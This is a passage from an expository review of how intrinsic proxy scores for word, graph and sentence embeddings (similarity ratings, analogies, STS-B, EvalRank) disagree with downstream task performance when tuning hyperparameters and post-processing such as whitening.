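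The HOPE method scores how closely two nodes are connected by adding up the paths between them, multiplying a path's weight by a factor β for each additional step. On both a protein network and a network of physicists, the best β was 1/64 for reconstruction and 1/16 for link prediction, which looks for hidden links. Relative to a direct link, a connection through one intermediate node therefore counted four times as much in link prediction as in reconstruction. Reconstruction needs only the direct links, which are already in the data. To predict whether two physicists will write a paper together, it helps to know that they share many co-authors.

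Vector length had a similar effect. Longer vectors generally improved reconstruction but did not improve link prediction on the protein network or on a network of bloggers. For SDNE, a neural-network method, link prediction on the protein network got much worse when vectors had more than eight numbers. Goyal and Ferrara suggest that the longer vectors overfit the observed links. A developer who used reconstruction as a proxy for predicting new links would choose vectors that are too long.

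On the same protein network, two downstream tasks called for opposite node2vec settings. node2vec takes random walks through the network and trains on the resulting sequences of nodes, much as word2vec trains on sentences. A setting called q controls how far the walks stray, with high values keeping them near their starting point. High values gave better link prediction, while low values gave better node classification. Links depend largely on a protein's immediate surroundings, whereas proteins with the same label may lie far apart. Goyal and Ferrara explain the difference in more detail in terms of communities and roles, but they aren't consistent about which of the two a low q captures.

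### When the tests lead to the same settings

Sometimes the same setting wins under different proxies. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, using more than one negative sample improved skip-gram's best score on all eight tests, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, so a developer could have tuned this setting on any of them.

Lau and Baldwin tuned doc2vec separately for finding duplicate questions on web forums and for rating the similarity of short sentences. For the simpler version of doc2vec, which uses only the document's vector to predict words, the best settings were:

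| Setting | Duplicate questions | Sentence similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector length | 300 | 300 |
| Window | 15 | 15 |
| Subsampling threshold | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Negative samples | 5 | 5 |
| Fewest occurrences for a word to be kept | 5 | 1 |
| Passes over the text | 20 | 400 |

The two settings that differ may reflect the amount of text as much as the task. The forum collections averaged 4.3 million words and the sentences only half a million, so training on the sentences took more passes to cover as many examples, and dropping rare words would do more harm. The more complex version of doc2vec had the same best vector length, window, subsampling threshold and number of negative samples on both tasks. But both tasks involve judging whether two texts mean nearly the same thing, so this agreement doesn't guarantee that the settings would suit a different task, such as sorting documents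 by topic.

### Comparisons that tuning reversed

The choice of settings can also decide which algorithm appears best. In 2014 Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski concluded that methods such as word2vec clearly beat older counting methods, such as PPMI and SVD. According to Levy and colleagues, Baroni and colleagues had compared word2vec with its recommended settings against counting methods that lacked the equivalent features. They had also used a standard form of SVD that performs badly. With a window of two words and the other features switched off, this form averaged 0.551 on the similarity ratings, compared with about 0.61 for two alternatives.

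After Levy and colleagues tuned every method, skip-gram's average on the similarity ratings was slightly below SVD's for windows of 2 and 5. On Google's analogies, skip-gram led PPMI by only 3.7 points. It had a large lead on the MSR analogies, which test grammar, so whether word2vec beats count-based methods depends mainly on how much weight one gives to grammar. The settings could change the ranking even on a single test. On SimLex-999, SVD led skip-gram 0.422 to 0.401 with the optional features off, but skip-gram led 0.423 to 0.402 with most of word2vec's recommended settings.

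Pennington, Socher and Manning had reported in the same year that GloVe beat skip-gram. They had added neighbour vectors for GloVe but not for skip-gram, and had tested on Google's analogies but not the MSR set. When both methods used the same text and options, skip-gram did better on every test, except that GloVe led by 0.8 points on Google's analogies when the program added the cosines instead of multiplying them.

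Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found a similar reversal for recommendations. With its published settings, Meta-Prod2vec scored 19.41 on 30Music, against 11.16 for default word2vec, but word2vec scored higher once the researchers tuned both.

For doc2vec, Le and Mikolov reported that the more complex version, which also uses neighbouring words, was consistently better. On its own, it reached an error rate of 7.63 percent on film reviews. Lau and Baldwin found the simpler version at least as good on nine of twelve forums, and Dynomant and colleagues measured 25.8 percent shared subject terms for the simpler version and 18.1 percent for the more complex one. Differences in training or software are a more likely cause of this disagreement than the choice of proxy, because Gensim's developers found the simpler version better even on the film reviews. Lau and Baldwin also report that other researchers,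 including Mikolov, had trouble reproducing the original result.

The complex version did clearly better on one forum about the English language, with a ROC AUC of 0.90 against 0.84. Lau and Baldwin suggest that word order matters more there because many questions are about grammar. A developer who tuned only on that forum would have picked the version that did the same or worse on most of the others.

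### Newer text-embedding models

All the experiments described so far used methods from 2018 or earlier. Researchers have since varied settings of neural text-embedding models, usually one at a time, and found conflicts there too.

The largest conflict comes from a choice about vector length in the geometric sense. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, also tried dividing by only one of them. For a query q and a document d, dividing only by the query's length gives

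score = (length of d) × cos(q, d)

With this formula, training can teach the model to give useful documents longer vectors, so that they rank higher for every query. Feng and Watanabe trained Contriever, a search model, this way. Its nDCG@10 on BEIR, a collection of search tests, rose from 41.0 with cosine to 44.0. On BRIGHT, whose questions require reasoning, it rose from 7.4 to 12.7. But on a standard test of sentence similarity, dividing by only one length lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.788 to 0.413. Swapping the two sentences generally changes the formula's score, but not the human rating.

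A developer who tuned for search would therefore choose the one-sided formula, but would reject it if they used sentence similarity as a proxy for search. The best choice also depends on the model. With a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters and 82,000 training examples, dividing only by the query's length scored 29.7 on BEIR, against 42.6 for cosine. A smaller test of the same kind was a good guide, however, since scores on about 10,000 passages ranked the formulas in the same order as searches through 8.8 million documents.

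Temperature, the constant that scales similarities in the contrastive loss, produces a milder conflict. A low temperature concentrates training on the wrong answers that most resemble the right one, which helps with fine distinctions. *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE* (2025) changed only this setting and found that 0.03 was best overall. But the same value hurt clustering, where the vectors have to form broad groups.

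Other tests agree about temperature. In *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025), low values worked best both for finding documents and for reordering a list of candidates. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to imitate the similarities computed by another model. This process has a temperature of its own, and 0.05 gave the best averages on both Chinese and English tasks:

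| Temperature | Chinese tasks | English tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 68.06 | 67.85 |
| 0.05 | 70.72 | 68.63 |
| 0.1 | 67.10 | 66.60 |

These are averages over many tasks, so they could still hide conflicts like the one over clustering.

González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025), in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, compared two ways of making related pairs from unlabelled scientific abstracts. Cropping takes two different passages from the same abstract. Dropout feeds one passage through the model twice, with different parts of the model randomly switched off. Cropping did better on 16 of 19 tasks, with an average of 51.8 percent against 46.9 for dropout. The three exceptions all involved judging opinions, in product reviews, film reviews and tweets. A likely reason is that two passages from the same abstract share a topic, so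 training on them teaches the model more about topics than attitudes. Training with cropping raised the model's average on two search tasks by 20 points but lowered its score on product reviews from 66.5 to 62.5.

The best layer also varied by task. These models process text in a series of layers, and a developer can take the vector from any of them. After training with cropping, the last layer was best on average, but the second-to-last layer was better for classification and sentence similarity.

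An average over tasks can hide such losses. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) describes six successive training recipes for a Persian search model, scored on eight tasks. Increasing the batch from 64 examples to 512 raised the mean by 3.9 points, but the best recipe that didn't train the model to imitate a larger one still left some tasks worse than before training. Adding imitation raised the mean by another 6.8 points and improved all eight tasks.

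## Comparisons of proxy scores with performance on downstream tasks

Most of the experiments described so far compare one proxy score with another. Researchers have also tested whether the configuration with the best intrinsic score performs best on downstream tasks. The best-known comparison of this kind is in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo, 2016).

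### Nine windows and three tagging tasks

Chiu and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on 3.8 billion words of English, using nine context windows from 1 to 30 words and word2vec's defaults for the other settings. They scored each embedding on eight sets of human-rated word pairs, then used it in three tagging tasks, in which a small neural network labels the words of a sentence. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Chunking marks where phrases begin and end, and named-entity recognition marks the names of people, places and organisations. They scored the last two tasks by F-score, which combines the share of marked phrases that are right with the share of true phrases that the network found.

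| Window | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | Chunking | Named entities | Parts of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.621 | 0.344 | 0.9143 | 0.8522 | 0.9691 |
| 5 | 0.673 | 0.314 | 0.9052 | 0.8475 | 0.9674 |
| 16 | 0.699 | 0.291 | 0.8821 | 0.8410 | 0.9614 |
| 25 | 0.700 | 0.281 | 0.8694 | 0.8399 | 0.9560 |
| 30 | 0.698 | 0.271 | 0.8604 | 0.8374 | 0.9531 |

A developer who chose by WordSim-353 would pick a window of 25. Compared with a window of 1, this lowers the chunking score from 0.9143 to 0.8694 and raises the share of words labelled with the wrong part of speech from 3.1 to 4.4 percent. A developer who chose by SimLex-999 would pick a window of 1, which is the best for all three tasks. Over the narrower windows, the WordSim-353 score rises steadily with window size while performance on all three tasks falls. This is a mismatch between the proxy and the goal rather than selection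 noise, so more word pairs of the WordSim kind would probably not help.

For each set of word pairs, the next table shows the window selected with it, the chunking score with that window, and the rank correlations between scores on the set and scores on each of the three tasks across the nine windows.

| Word pairs | Window chosen | Chunking score | Correlation: chunking | Correlation: named entities | Correlation: parts of speech |
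| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimLex-999 | 1 | 0.9143 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MTurk-771 | 4 | 0.9058 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Rare Words | 5 | 0.9052 | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| MTurk-287 | 20 | 0.8761 | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| MC-30 | 20 | 0.8761 | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.90 |
| WordSim-353 | 25 | 0.8694 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | 25 | 0.8694 | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| YP-130 | 30 | 0.8604 | −0.82 | −0.93 | −0.50 |

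A few of these published correlations seem to be misprints. The Rare Words row repeats the MTurk-287 row, but the underlying scores give −0.42, −0.19 and −0.40 for Rare Words, and −0.88 for YP-130 and parts of speech. These values have the same signs as the published ones.

### Similarity, relatedness and grammar

Chiu and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between similarity and relatedness. In MEN, the near-synonyms "stair" and "staircase" have a high rating, but so do "rain" and "storm", which are only associated. A wide window brings associated words together, so it raises the score on MEN but lowers it on SimLex-999, where raters judged strict similarity. Tagging depends on a word's grammatical role, which is best inferred from its closest neighbours. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of one word pairs "discovers" with its subject, "scientist",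 and its object, "star". A wider window adds "telescope", which provides more information about the topic than about the verb.

They checked this explanation on two subsets of WordSim. Between windows of 1 and 30, the score on the relatedness subset rose from 0.543 to 0.651, while the score on the similarity subset rose only from 0.747 to 0.778. These results support the explanation only in part, because the similarity subset still had its best score at a window of 16, and choosing that window would have lowered the chunking score by 3.2 points.

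How well an embedding captures grammar may explain its downstream performance better than its similarity score does. Rogers, Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018), in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, examined the nearest neighbours of 908 words in 60 embeddings. Embeddings scored high on tagging when many neighbours shared the word's part of speech, grammatical form, stem or affix. The usual similarity ratings do not measure this directly.

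### How much the design can support

Chiu and colleagues varied only the window size, so their correlations cover only searches over window size. They also kept the vectors fixed while the tagger trained, to bring out the differences between embeddings. A tagger that can adjust the vectors could correct some of their flaws, and one with other sources of information would depend less on them.

The correlations near 1 and −1 are weaker evidence than they seem. If one score rises steadily with the window and another falls steadily, their rank correlation is exactly −1, however small the changes are and whatever causes them. Two steady trends can only run in the same direction or in opposite ones, so a correlation of 1 or −1 can easily arise by coincidence, whereas two independent rankings of nine unrelated configurations would agree perfectly only once in 362,880 cases. The 24 correlations in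 the table therefore reflect only a handful of trends. The experiment still shows that widening the window made all three taggers worse while raising most similarity scores, and the losses are large. The part-of-speech score, measured on about 130,000 test words, has a standard error of only 0.05 points.

### Biomedical vectors with two windows

A companion study varied more settings. Chiu, Crichton and colleagues (2016), in *How to Train Good Word Embeddings for Biomedical NLP*, trained word2vec on biomedical articles and changed six settings one at a time. The intrinsic scores came from about 1,150 pairs of medical terms rated for similarity or relatedness. The downstream tasks were two kinds of named-entity recognition, one for genes and one for proteins, cells and similar entities. The table shows some of the changes for vectors trained on PubMed abstracts:

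| Setting | Change | Similarity score | F-score on gene names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context window | 1 → 30 | 0.425 → 0.627 | 60.9 → 59.2 |
| Vector length | 25 → 200 | 0.466 → 0.551 | 55.8 → 61.2 |
| Fewest occurrences for a word to be kept | 5 → 1,000 | 0.544 → 0.622 | 60.5 → 58.7 |
| Subsampling threshold | 0.001 → 0.00001 | 0.545 → 0.589 | 59.9 → 59.0 |
| Learning rate | 0.025 → 0.05 | 0.543 → 0.584 | 59.8 → 60.8 |
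| Negative samples | 1 → 10 | 0.505 → 0.553 | 60.8 → 61.5 |

All six changes raise the similarity score, but only the longer vectors clearly help find gene names. Changes of a point or less in the F-score mean little here, because the default configuration's own F-score varies between 59.5 and 60.5. The study reports that configuration once for each setting, apparently from separate runs. Its similarity score varies only between 0.540 and 0.550. The downstream score was thus closer to the goal but much noisier, which is one reason developers like intrinsic scores.

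Window size affected the gene-name scores more when the text included full articles, where the score fell from 61.3 to 57.8. On the other task, the vectors from PubMed abstracts did equally well with windows of 1 and 30, so the conflict between proxy and downstream scores doesn't occur on every tagging task.

The gain from dropping rare words is an artefact of how the similarity score is usually computed, which skips any pair with a word that the embedding lacks. When Chiu and colleagues dropped all words with fewer than 400 occurrences, only about half of the pairs remained, all made up of common words. A grid search that included this setting would compare configurations on different sets of pairs without any warning.

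No single window suited both purposes, so the team released two embeddings. The one with a window of 30 had a similarity score of 0.652, compared with 0.560 for the one with a window of 2. But it did worse on separate test data for the downstream tasks, scoring 75.5 against 76.9 on gene names and 63.2 against 64.1 on the other task. An older embedding with word2vec's default settings scored 77.0 on gene names, higher than both tuned embeddings.

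In *BioWordVec, improving biomedical word embeddings with subword information and MeSH*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) followed the same practice. They used fastText, which builds a word's vector from fragments of its spelling, and added sequences of terms from MeSH, the US National Library of Medicine's subject headings.

| | Chiu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | word2vec skip-gram | fastText skip-gram |
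| Text | PubMed | PubMed and MeSH |
| Vector length | 200 | 200 |
| Negative samples | 10 | 10 |
| Window for similarity | 30 | 20 |
| Window for downstream tasks | 2 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues chose their windows in preliminary experiments and published no comparison of the two, so their release adds little independent evidence. It does show that a wide window can be appropriate. According to the data record, *BioWordVec*, the wide-window file is for measuring the similarity of words, terms or sentences, and the other file is for input to programs that classify texts or extract relations. For finding similar sentences in clinical notes, a similarity score is close to a measure of the task itself.

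Their results also suggest that stronger models depend less on the choice of embedding. In identifying drug interactions, their vectors beat general-purpose word2vec vectors by 5.1 points with a simple neural network, but by only 3.3 points with a more elaborate one.

### What it costs to tune on the wrong score

Galea, Laponogov and Veselkov (2018), in *Sub-word information in pre-trained biomedical word representations*, repeated the biomedical experiments with a better tagger and found much the same trends. They then measured the loss directly. For both word2vec and fastText, they trained one embedding with the settings that had done best on intrinsic tests and another with the settings that had done best on named-entity recognition:

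| Method | Settings tuned on | Similarity score | Genes | Proteins and cells | Chemicals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | Intrinsic tests | 0.726 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| word2vec | Downstream tasks | 0.506 | 77.1 | 73.6 | 88.9 |
| fastText | Intrinsic tests | 0.694 | 76.5 | 72.5 | 88.9 |
| fastText | Downstream tasks | 0.479 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 90.1 |

Tuning on the intrinsic tests lowered downstream performance by 0.7 to 3.2 points, a moderate loss given how widely the embeddings' similarity scores differ. The similarity score also ranks word2vec above fastText, although fastText did better on all three tasks in both comparisons. Galea and colleagues attribute fastText's better results to names such as "1,2-dichloromethane", whose parts carry meaning and which may never occur in the training text. word2vec has no vector for an unseen name, but fastText can build one from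 the name's fragments.

### Vector length and the type of context

Outside biomedicine, Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, varied vector length and what counts as a word's context. They used windows of 1, 5 and 10 words, dependency contexts (the words grammatically linked to a word) and substitute contexts (words that could take its place in the sentence). They trained skip-gram on about 10 billion words.

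Scores on the intrinsic tests rose with vector length and came close to their best at about 300 numbers, whatever the context. The downstream tasks had no such common optimum. The table gives the best result among the context types at each length (Melamud and colleagues tested the longest vectors only on sentiment):

| Vector length | Sentiment of sentences | Parsing | Named entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
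| 50 | 77.3 | 88.9 | 93.3 |
| 200 | 80.2 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| 600 | 82.3 | not tested | not tested |

For parsing, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, vectors of 50 numbers were enough, and for named-entity recognition longer vectors did slightly worse. Sentiment classification was still improving at 600 numbers. The sentiment program averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence and had no other information, which may be why it needed more numbers. The named-entity program already had many other features, and it had only 204,000 words of labelled text to learn how to use the vectors from. The best length seems to depend on the embedding and also on the program and its training data, which an intrinsic test cannot measure.

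The proxy sometimes predicted which context type would work best downstream. Dependency contexts gave the best scores on both SimLex-999 and parsing. But the widest window was best on related word pairs and worst for parsing. On the other tasks, no context type was clearly ahead. For sentiment, the best context type was substitutes at 50 dimensions, a window of 10 at 200, and a window of 1 at 600. With only 872 test sentences, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so these differences may well be due to chance.

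Melamud and colleagues also tuned directly on a proxy. They merged pairs of embeddings with a statistical method and used Bayesian optimisation to choose its settings, scoring them on either SimLex-999 or the related pairs from WordSim. The merged vectors did worse than single embeddings on every downstream task. Merging with SVD also failed, so the proxy may not be the cause.

### High analogy scores and poor task scores

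Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2020), in *Word2Vec*, ran a grid search over vector length, window, training method and number of passes, then tested a few of the embeddings on downstream tasks. They compared these with Google's published vectors, trained on 100 billion words of news. Google's vectors got 74.0 percent of the analogies right, against 50.2 percent for the best embedding from the small Simple English Wikipedia. But when the task was to judge whether film reviews were favourable, the program was right 55.0 percent of the time with Google's vectors and 80.2 percent with the Wikipedia vectors.

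This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Half of the reviews were favourable, so 55 percent is hardly better than guessing, and two of the other three pretrained embeddings did no better. An untuned embedding layer, which starts from random numbers, reached 80.4 percent. So many results near chance suggest a problem in training the classifier rather than a lack of information about sentiment in the vectors. On named entities, Google's vectors and an embedding with an analogy score of 68.4 percent performed almost equally well, and the difference could be due to chance. The Wikipedia embedding that did well on reviews also had the best analogy score of the embeddings trained on the same text. The results support the study's cautious conclusion that high analogy scores don't always go with high task scores, but the study tested too few embeddings to show how often they diverge.

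The ranking of embedding methods can also depend on the model that uses the vectors. Wang and colleagues compared six methods on sentiment analysis. No method was clearly ahead with a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words. The differences were larger with an LSTM, which reads the text in sequence, and Dict2vec and fastText did worst. Yet Dict2vec, which draws on dictionaries, had the best score on rare words and on the larger of two sets of verb pairs, though it had the worst score on the smaller set.

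### When an intrinsic score did predict task performance

Two larger studies had more encouraging results. Rogers and colleagues tested their 60 embeddings on eight downstream tasks. Intrinsic scores correlated only weakly with performance on the three tagging tasks, but they did correlate with performance on the other five: two kinds of sentiment analysis, separating opinion from plot summary, identifying relations between nouns, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Rogers and colleagues point out that Chiu and colleagues had only nine data points and looked only at tagging.

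Torregrossa, Claveau and colleagues (2020), in *On the Correlation of Word Embedding Evaluation Metrics*, trained 140 fastText embeddings with randomly chosen settings. Intrinsic scores had moderate positive correlations with performance on sentiment analysis, news classification and named-entity recognition. They suggest that correlations appear when all the embeddings come from one algorithm, and cite Qiu, Li and colleagues, who found significant correlations for Chinese embeddings made with a single method in *Revisiting correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluations of word embeddings*. In contrast, Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, compared different methods and found that their ranking depended on the evaluation.

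But the use of a single algorithm can't be the whole explanation. Chiu and colleagues used only skip-gram and found negative correlations, while Rogers and colleagues mixed three algorithms and found positive ones. The embeddings in the two larger studies varied widely in quality. Vector lengths ran from 25 to 500 in one study and from 20 to 150 in the other. Some of Torregrossa and colleagues' embeddings were trained in a single pass over a tenth of Wikipedia at a very low learning rate. Such embeddings do poorly on almost any task, so their intrinsic and downstream scores fall together. Torregrossa and colleagues' F-scores on named entities ranged from roughly 0.7 to 0.9, whereas Chiu and colleagues' scores on the same task differed by only 1.5 points. Rogers and colleagues also kept the window at two words wherever they used one, so they never varied the setting that causes the clearest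 conflict.

In the biomedical experiment, the rank correlation between the similarity score and performance on the gene-name task depends on which setting is varied. With the same abstracts, it is −0.82 across the nine windows and 0.40 across seven vector lengths. A study that mixed many lengths with a few windows would probably report a positive correlation, which would mislead a developer who used the score to choose a window.

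In *Understanding the Influence of Hyperparameters on Text Embeddings for Text Classification Tasks*, Witt and Seifert (2017) found that vector length strongly affected accuracy, but they detected no effect of window size. If window size has no effect on accuracy, a developer who follows a proxy that favours wide windows loses only training time.

### Correlation and the configuration at the top

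A search keeps only the configuration with the best proxy score, so the correlation between proxy and downstream scores across all configurations may not predict its downstream performance. If the two scores are jointly normal, the expected downstream gain from choosing by the proxy is proportional to their correlation, and a negative correlation means an expected loss. This expectation is an average over many searches, and it assumes that the two scores are related in the same way among the top configurations as among the rest.

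Rank correlation alone barely constrains the outcome of a single search. Suppose that a proxy ranks 100 configurations in the right order, except that it puts the worst one first. The rank correlation is still 0.94, but the search picks the worst configuration. If the proxy instead puts the best one first and ranks the other 99 in reverse, the search picks the best configuration even though the correlation is −0.94.

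A proxy can correlate poorly with downstream performance and still select a good setting. Rare Words correlates negatively with all three of Chiu and colleagues' tagging tasks, and they conclude that choosing at random would be better than using such a test. Yet it selects a window of 5, which scores above the average of the nine windows on every task (0.9052 against 0.8909 for chunking). MTurk-771, which has positive correlations, selects a window of 4, which is practically as good as 5. In the biomedical study, the correlation across vector lengths was only 0.40, but the length with the best similarity score, 200, was also the best for gene names.

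A correlation measured over a wide range of configurations is also a poor guide to the correlation among the good ones. If proxy and task scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.6 across all configurations, their correlation within the top tenth by proxy score is only about 0.3. A developer who has already ruled out vectors that are too short or trained too briefly is working in that narrower range. Despite their positive results, Torregrossa and colleagues recommend tuning on the final task wherever possible.

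A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much downstream performance is lost by choosing with the proxy. MEN has nearly the same correlation with chunking (−0.98) as with part-of-speech tagging (−0.97), but choosing by MEN loses 4.5 points on chunking and 1.3 on tagging. The difference in downstream performance between the configuration the proxy selects and the best one available is more useful to a developer. Galea and colleagues' comparison comes close to measuring this. Because the difference depends on only two configurations, it is sensitive to chance, and a reliable estimate would need several searches with new training runs and new test cases.

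## Experiments that raise the score without improving the embedding

Developers often transform the finished vectors before using them, and each choice in this post-processing is another setting to tune. One is whether to add word2vec's neighbour vectors, an option Levy and colleagues included in their grid. Others are whether to subtract the average vector, how to rescale each dimension and how many dimensions to keep. None of this requires new training, so a developer can try many variants quickly, and some raise a proxy score a lot without making the vectors more useful.

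### How whitening changes the cosines

Whitening is a widely used form of post-processing for text embeddings. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) gives the formula

z = (x − m) U D^(−1/2)

where x is the original vector, written as a row, and z is the whitened one. The program works in three steps:

1. It computes the average vector m and subtracts it from every vector (centring).
2. It computes the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how strongly each two vary together. The columns of U are the directions in which the vectors vary without correlation, and the program rotates the vectors to these directions.
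3. It divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation, the square root of the matching entry in D, so that all coordinates have a variance of 1.

Some users then keep only the coordinates with the largest variance, as in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026). The number they keep is another setting.

Take four invented vectors: (12, 1), (12, −1), (8, 1) and (8, −1). Their average is (10, 0). The two dimensions have standard deviations of 2 and 1 and are uncorrelated, so no rotation is needed. The table shows the cosine between the first vector and each of the others:

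| Compared with (12, 1) | Original | Centred | Whitened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12, −1) | 0.986 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (8, 1) | 0.999 | −0.6 | 0 |
| (8, −1) | 0.979 | −1 | −1 |

The original vectors all point in nearly the same direction because they share the large component (10, 0). Centring removes that component and reverses the order of the two nearest neighbours. Dividing by the standard deviations then makes those two equally close.

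Anyone who knows m, U and D can reverse whitening and recover the original vectors, as long as no dimensions were dropped. More generally, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that invertible linear transformations preserve the information in vectors but can change their cosines. A cosine-based score can therefore rise even though the vectors contain no new information.

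### Higher similarity scores, lower sentiment accuracy

*Just Rank* (Wang, Kuo and Li, 2022) compared six ways of making sentence vectors, four of them based on Google's language model BERT. STS-B is a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity, and its score is 100 times the rank correlation with these ratings. SST2 and MR test whether a classifier can tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews, and their score is the percentage it classifies correctly.

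| Sentence vectors | STS-B | SST2 | MR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe word vectors | 47.95 | 79.52 | 77.54 |
| InferSent | 70.94 | 83.91 | 77.61 |
| BERT, vector of a special first token | 20.29 | 86.99 | 80.99 |
| BERT, average of the word vectors | 47.29 | 85.17 | 80.05 |
| The same average after BERT-flow | 71.76 | 80.67 | 77.01 |
| The same average after whitening | 71.79 | 80.23 | 77.96 |

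Whitening raised the similarity score of averaged BERT vectors by 24.5 points but lowered sentiment accuracy by 4.9 points on SST2 and 2.1 on MR. BERT-flow, which uses a more flexible transformation for the same purpose, had a similar effect. A developer who chose by STS-B score would pick the whitened vectors, which ranked fifth on SST2. The vectors with the lowest STS-B score ranked first on both sentiment tests.

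Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on more than 30 sentence embeddings, using whitening or a related step for post-processing. This raised the STS-B score of every embedding, but about 88 percent of them did better on SST2 without it. On customer reviews, about half did better without it.

Accuracy dropped even though whitening loses no information. The classifiers in these tests multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. Every such classifier on the original vectors has an equivalent on the whitened vectors, but training may not find it. Whitening enlarges the directions in which the vectors vary little. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) notes that models then learn more from those directions, and argues that this can make them worse on new data. If the small variations are mostly noise, a classifier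 trained on few examples will learn some of that noise.

To find out where the gain on STS-B came from, Wang and colleagues divided the pairs into overlapping groups by human rating and drew 3,000 from each. Whitening and BERT-flow helped mainly with dissimilar pairs, such as those rated between 0 and 2 out of 5. SBERT and SimCSE, which train BERT further on sentences, improved on plain BERT at every level of similarity and also do well on downstream tasks. This fits the example above. When all vectors share a large component, even unrelated sentences have high cosines, and centring spreads them apart. The rank correlation counts the order of unrelated pairs as much as the order of similar ones, but a search engine shows only the closest matches.

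### Cosine or Euclidean distance

The ranking of models on STS-B also depends on the measure used to compare embeddings. With cosine similarity, Wang and colleagues ranked them, from best to worst, as SBERT, SimCSE, whitened BERT, BERT-flow and averaged BERT. With Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, the order was SimCSE, SBERT, averaged BERT, BERT-flow and whitened BERT. Whitened BERT was therefore two places above averaged BERT with cosine similarity, but two places below it with Euclidean distance. Wang and colleagues conclude that some methods overfit to cosine similarity.

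This is weaker evidence against whitening than the loss on SST2. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, shows that for vectors of length 1

distance² = 2 × (1 − cosine)

so both measures rank neighbours identically. The two can disagree only if the vectors differ in length, and a developer who rescales every vector to length 1 gets the cosine ranking either way. The reversal matters for applications that compare unscaled vectors by distance.

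### EvalRank

Wang and colleagues propose a replacement, EvalRank, that tests only whether close pairs end up close. They took the top quarter of pairs by human rating from existing similarity sets and added a large background of other words or sentences. For each pair, the program ranks all the background items by their similarity to the first member and finds the position of the second:

rank = 1 + number of background items closer to the first member than the second is

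MRR = average of 1/rank over all pairs

Hits@k = share of pairs with a rank of k or better

If three pairs have ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53, Hits@1 is 1/3 and Hits@3 is 2/3. The word version has 5,514 pairs and a background of 22,207 words.

They then scored 38 sets of word vectors and measured how well each intrinsic score predicted the ranking on ten downstream tasks. The table gives the rank correlations for six of them:

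| Downstream task | WordSim-353 | Rare Words | EvalRank (MRR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment (SST2) | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment (MR) | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Purpose of a citation | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Opinion or fact | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Type of question | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase or not | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

EvalRank predicted results on all ten tasks better than WordSim-353. The new formula seems to matter more than the new mix of data. For sentence embeddings, the ordinary correlation score on the STR dataset had a correlation of −0.16 with SST2 accuracy, while EvalRank built from STR's most similar pairs reached 0.80.

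The 38 sets are 19 sets, each included with and without post-processing. They differ widely in quality, which tends to raise such correlations. All the downstream tasks are classification, so the results provide little evidence about search.

Nobody had tuned these embeddings for EvalRank, so the correlations don't show what would happen if developers did. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but one of their results suggests that EvalRank is harder to inflate than STS-B, though still possible to inflate. Whitening lowered BERT's Hits@1 from 51.7 to 46.5 percent and its MRR from 68.0 to 66.6, but raised its Hits@3 from 81.9 to 84.2. A developer who tuned on Hits@3 would therefore adopt whitening and do worse on SST2. Hits@1 is the safer choice here, and for sentences it also best predicted the downstream tasks. A larger search could still find other transformations that tighten the closest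 pairs and discard what a classifier needs, because EvalRank measures only how close those pairs are.

### Fitting 300 scale factors to the ratings

Whitening never uses the human ratings. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows what can happen when post-processing does use them. It starts from the fact that word2vec's loss depends only on dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors. If someone triples the first number in every word vector and divides the first number in every neighbour vector by three, these dot products stay the same. The loss therefore stays the same too, and training gives no reason to prefer either version. But the cosines between words change. For example, the word vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, and after the change they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

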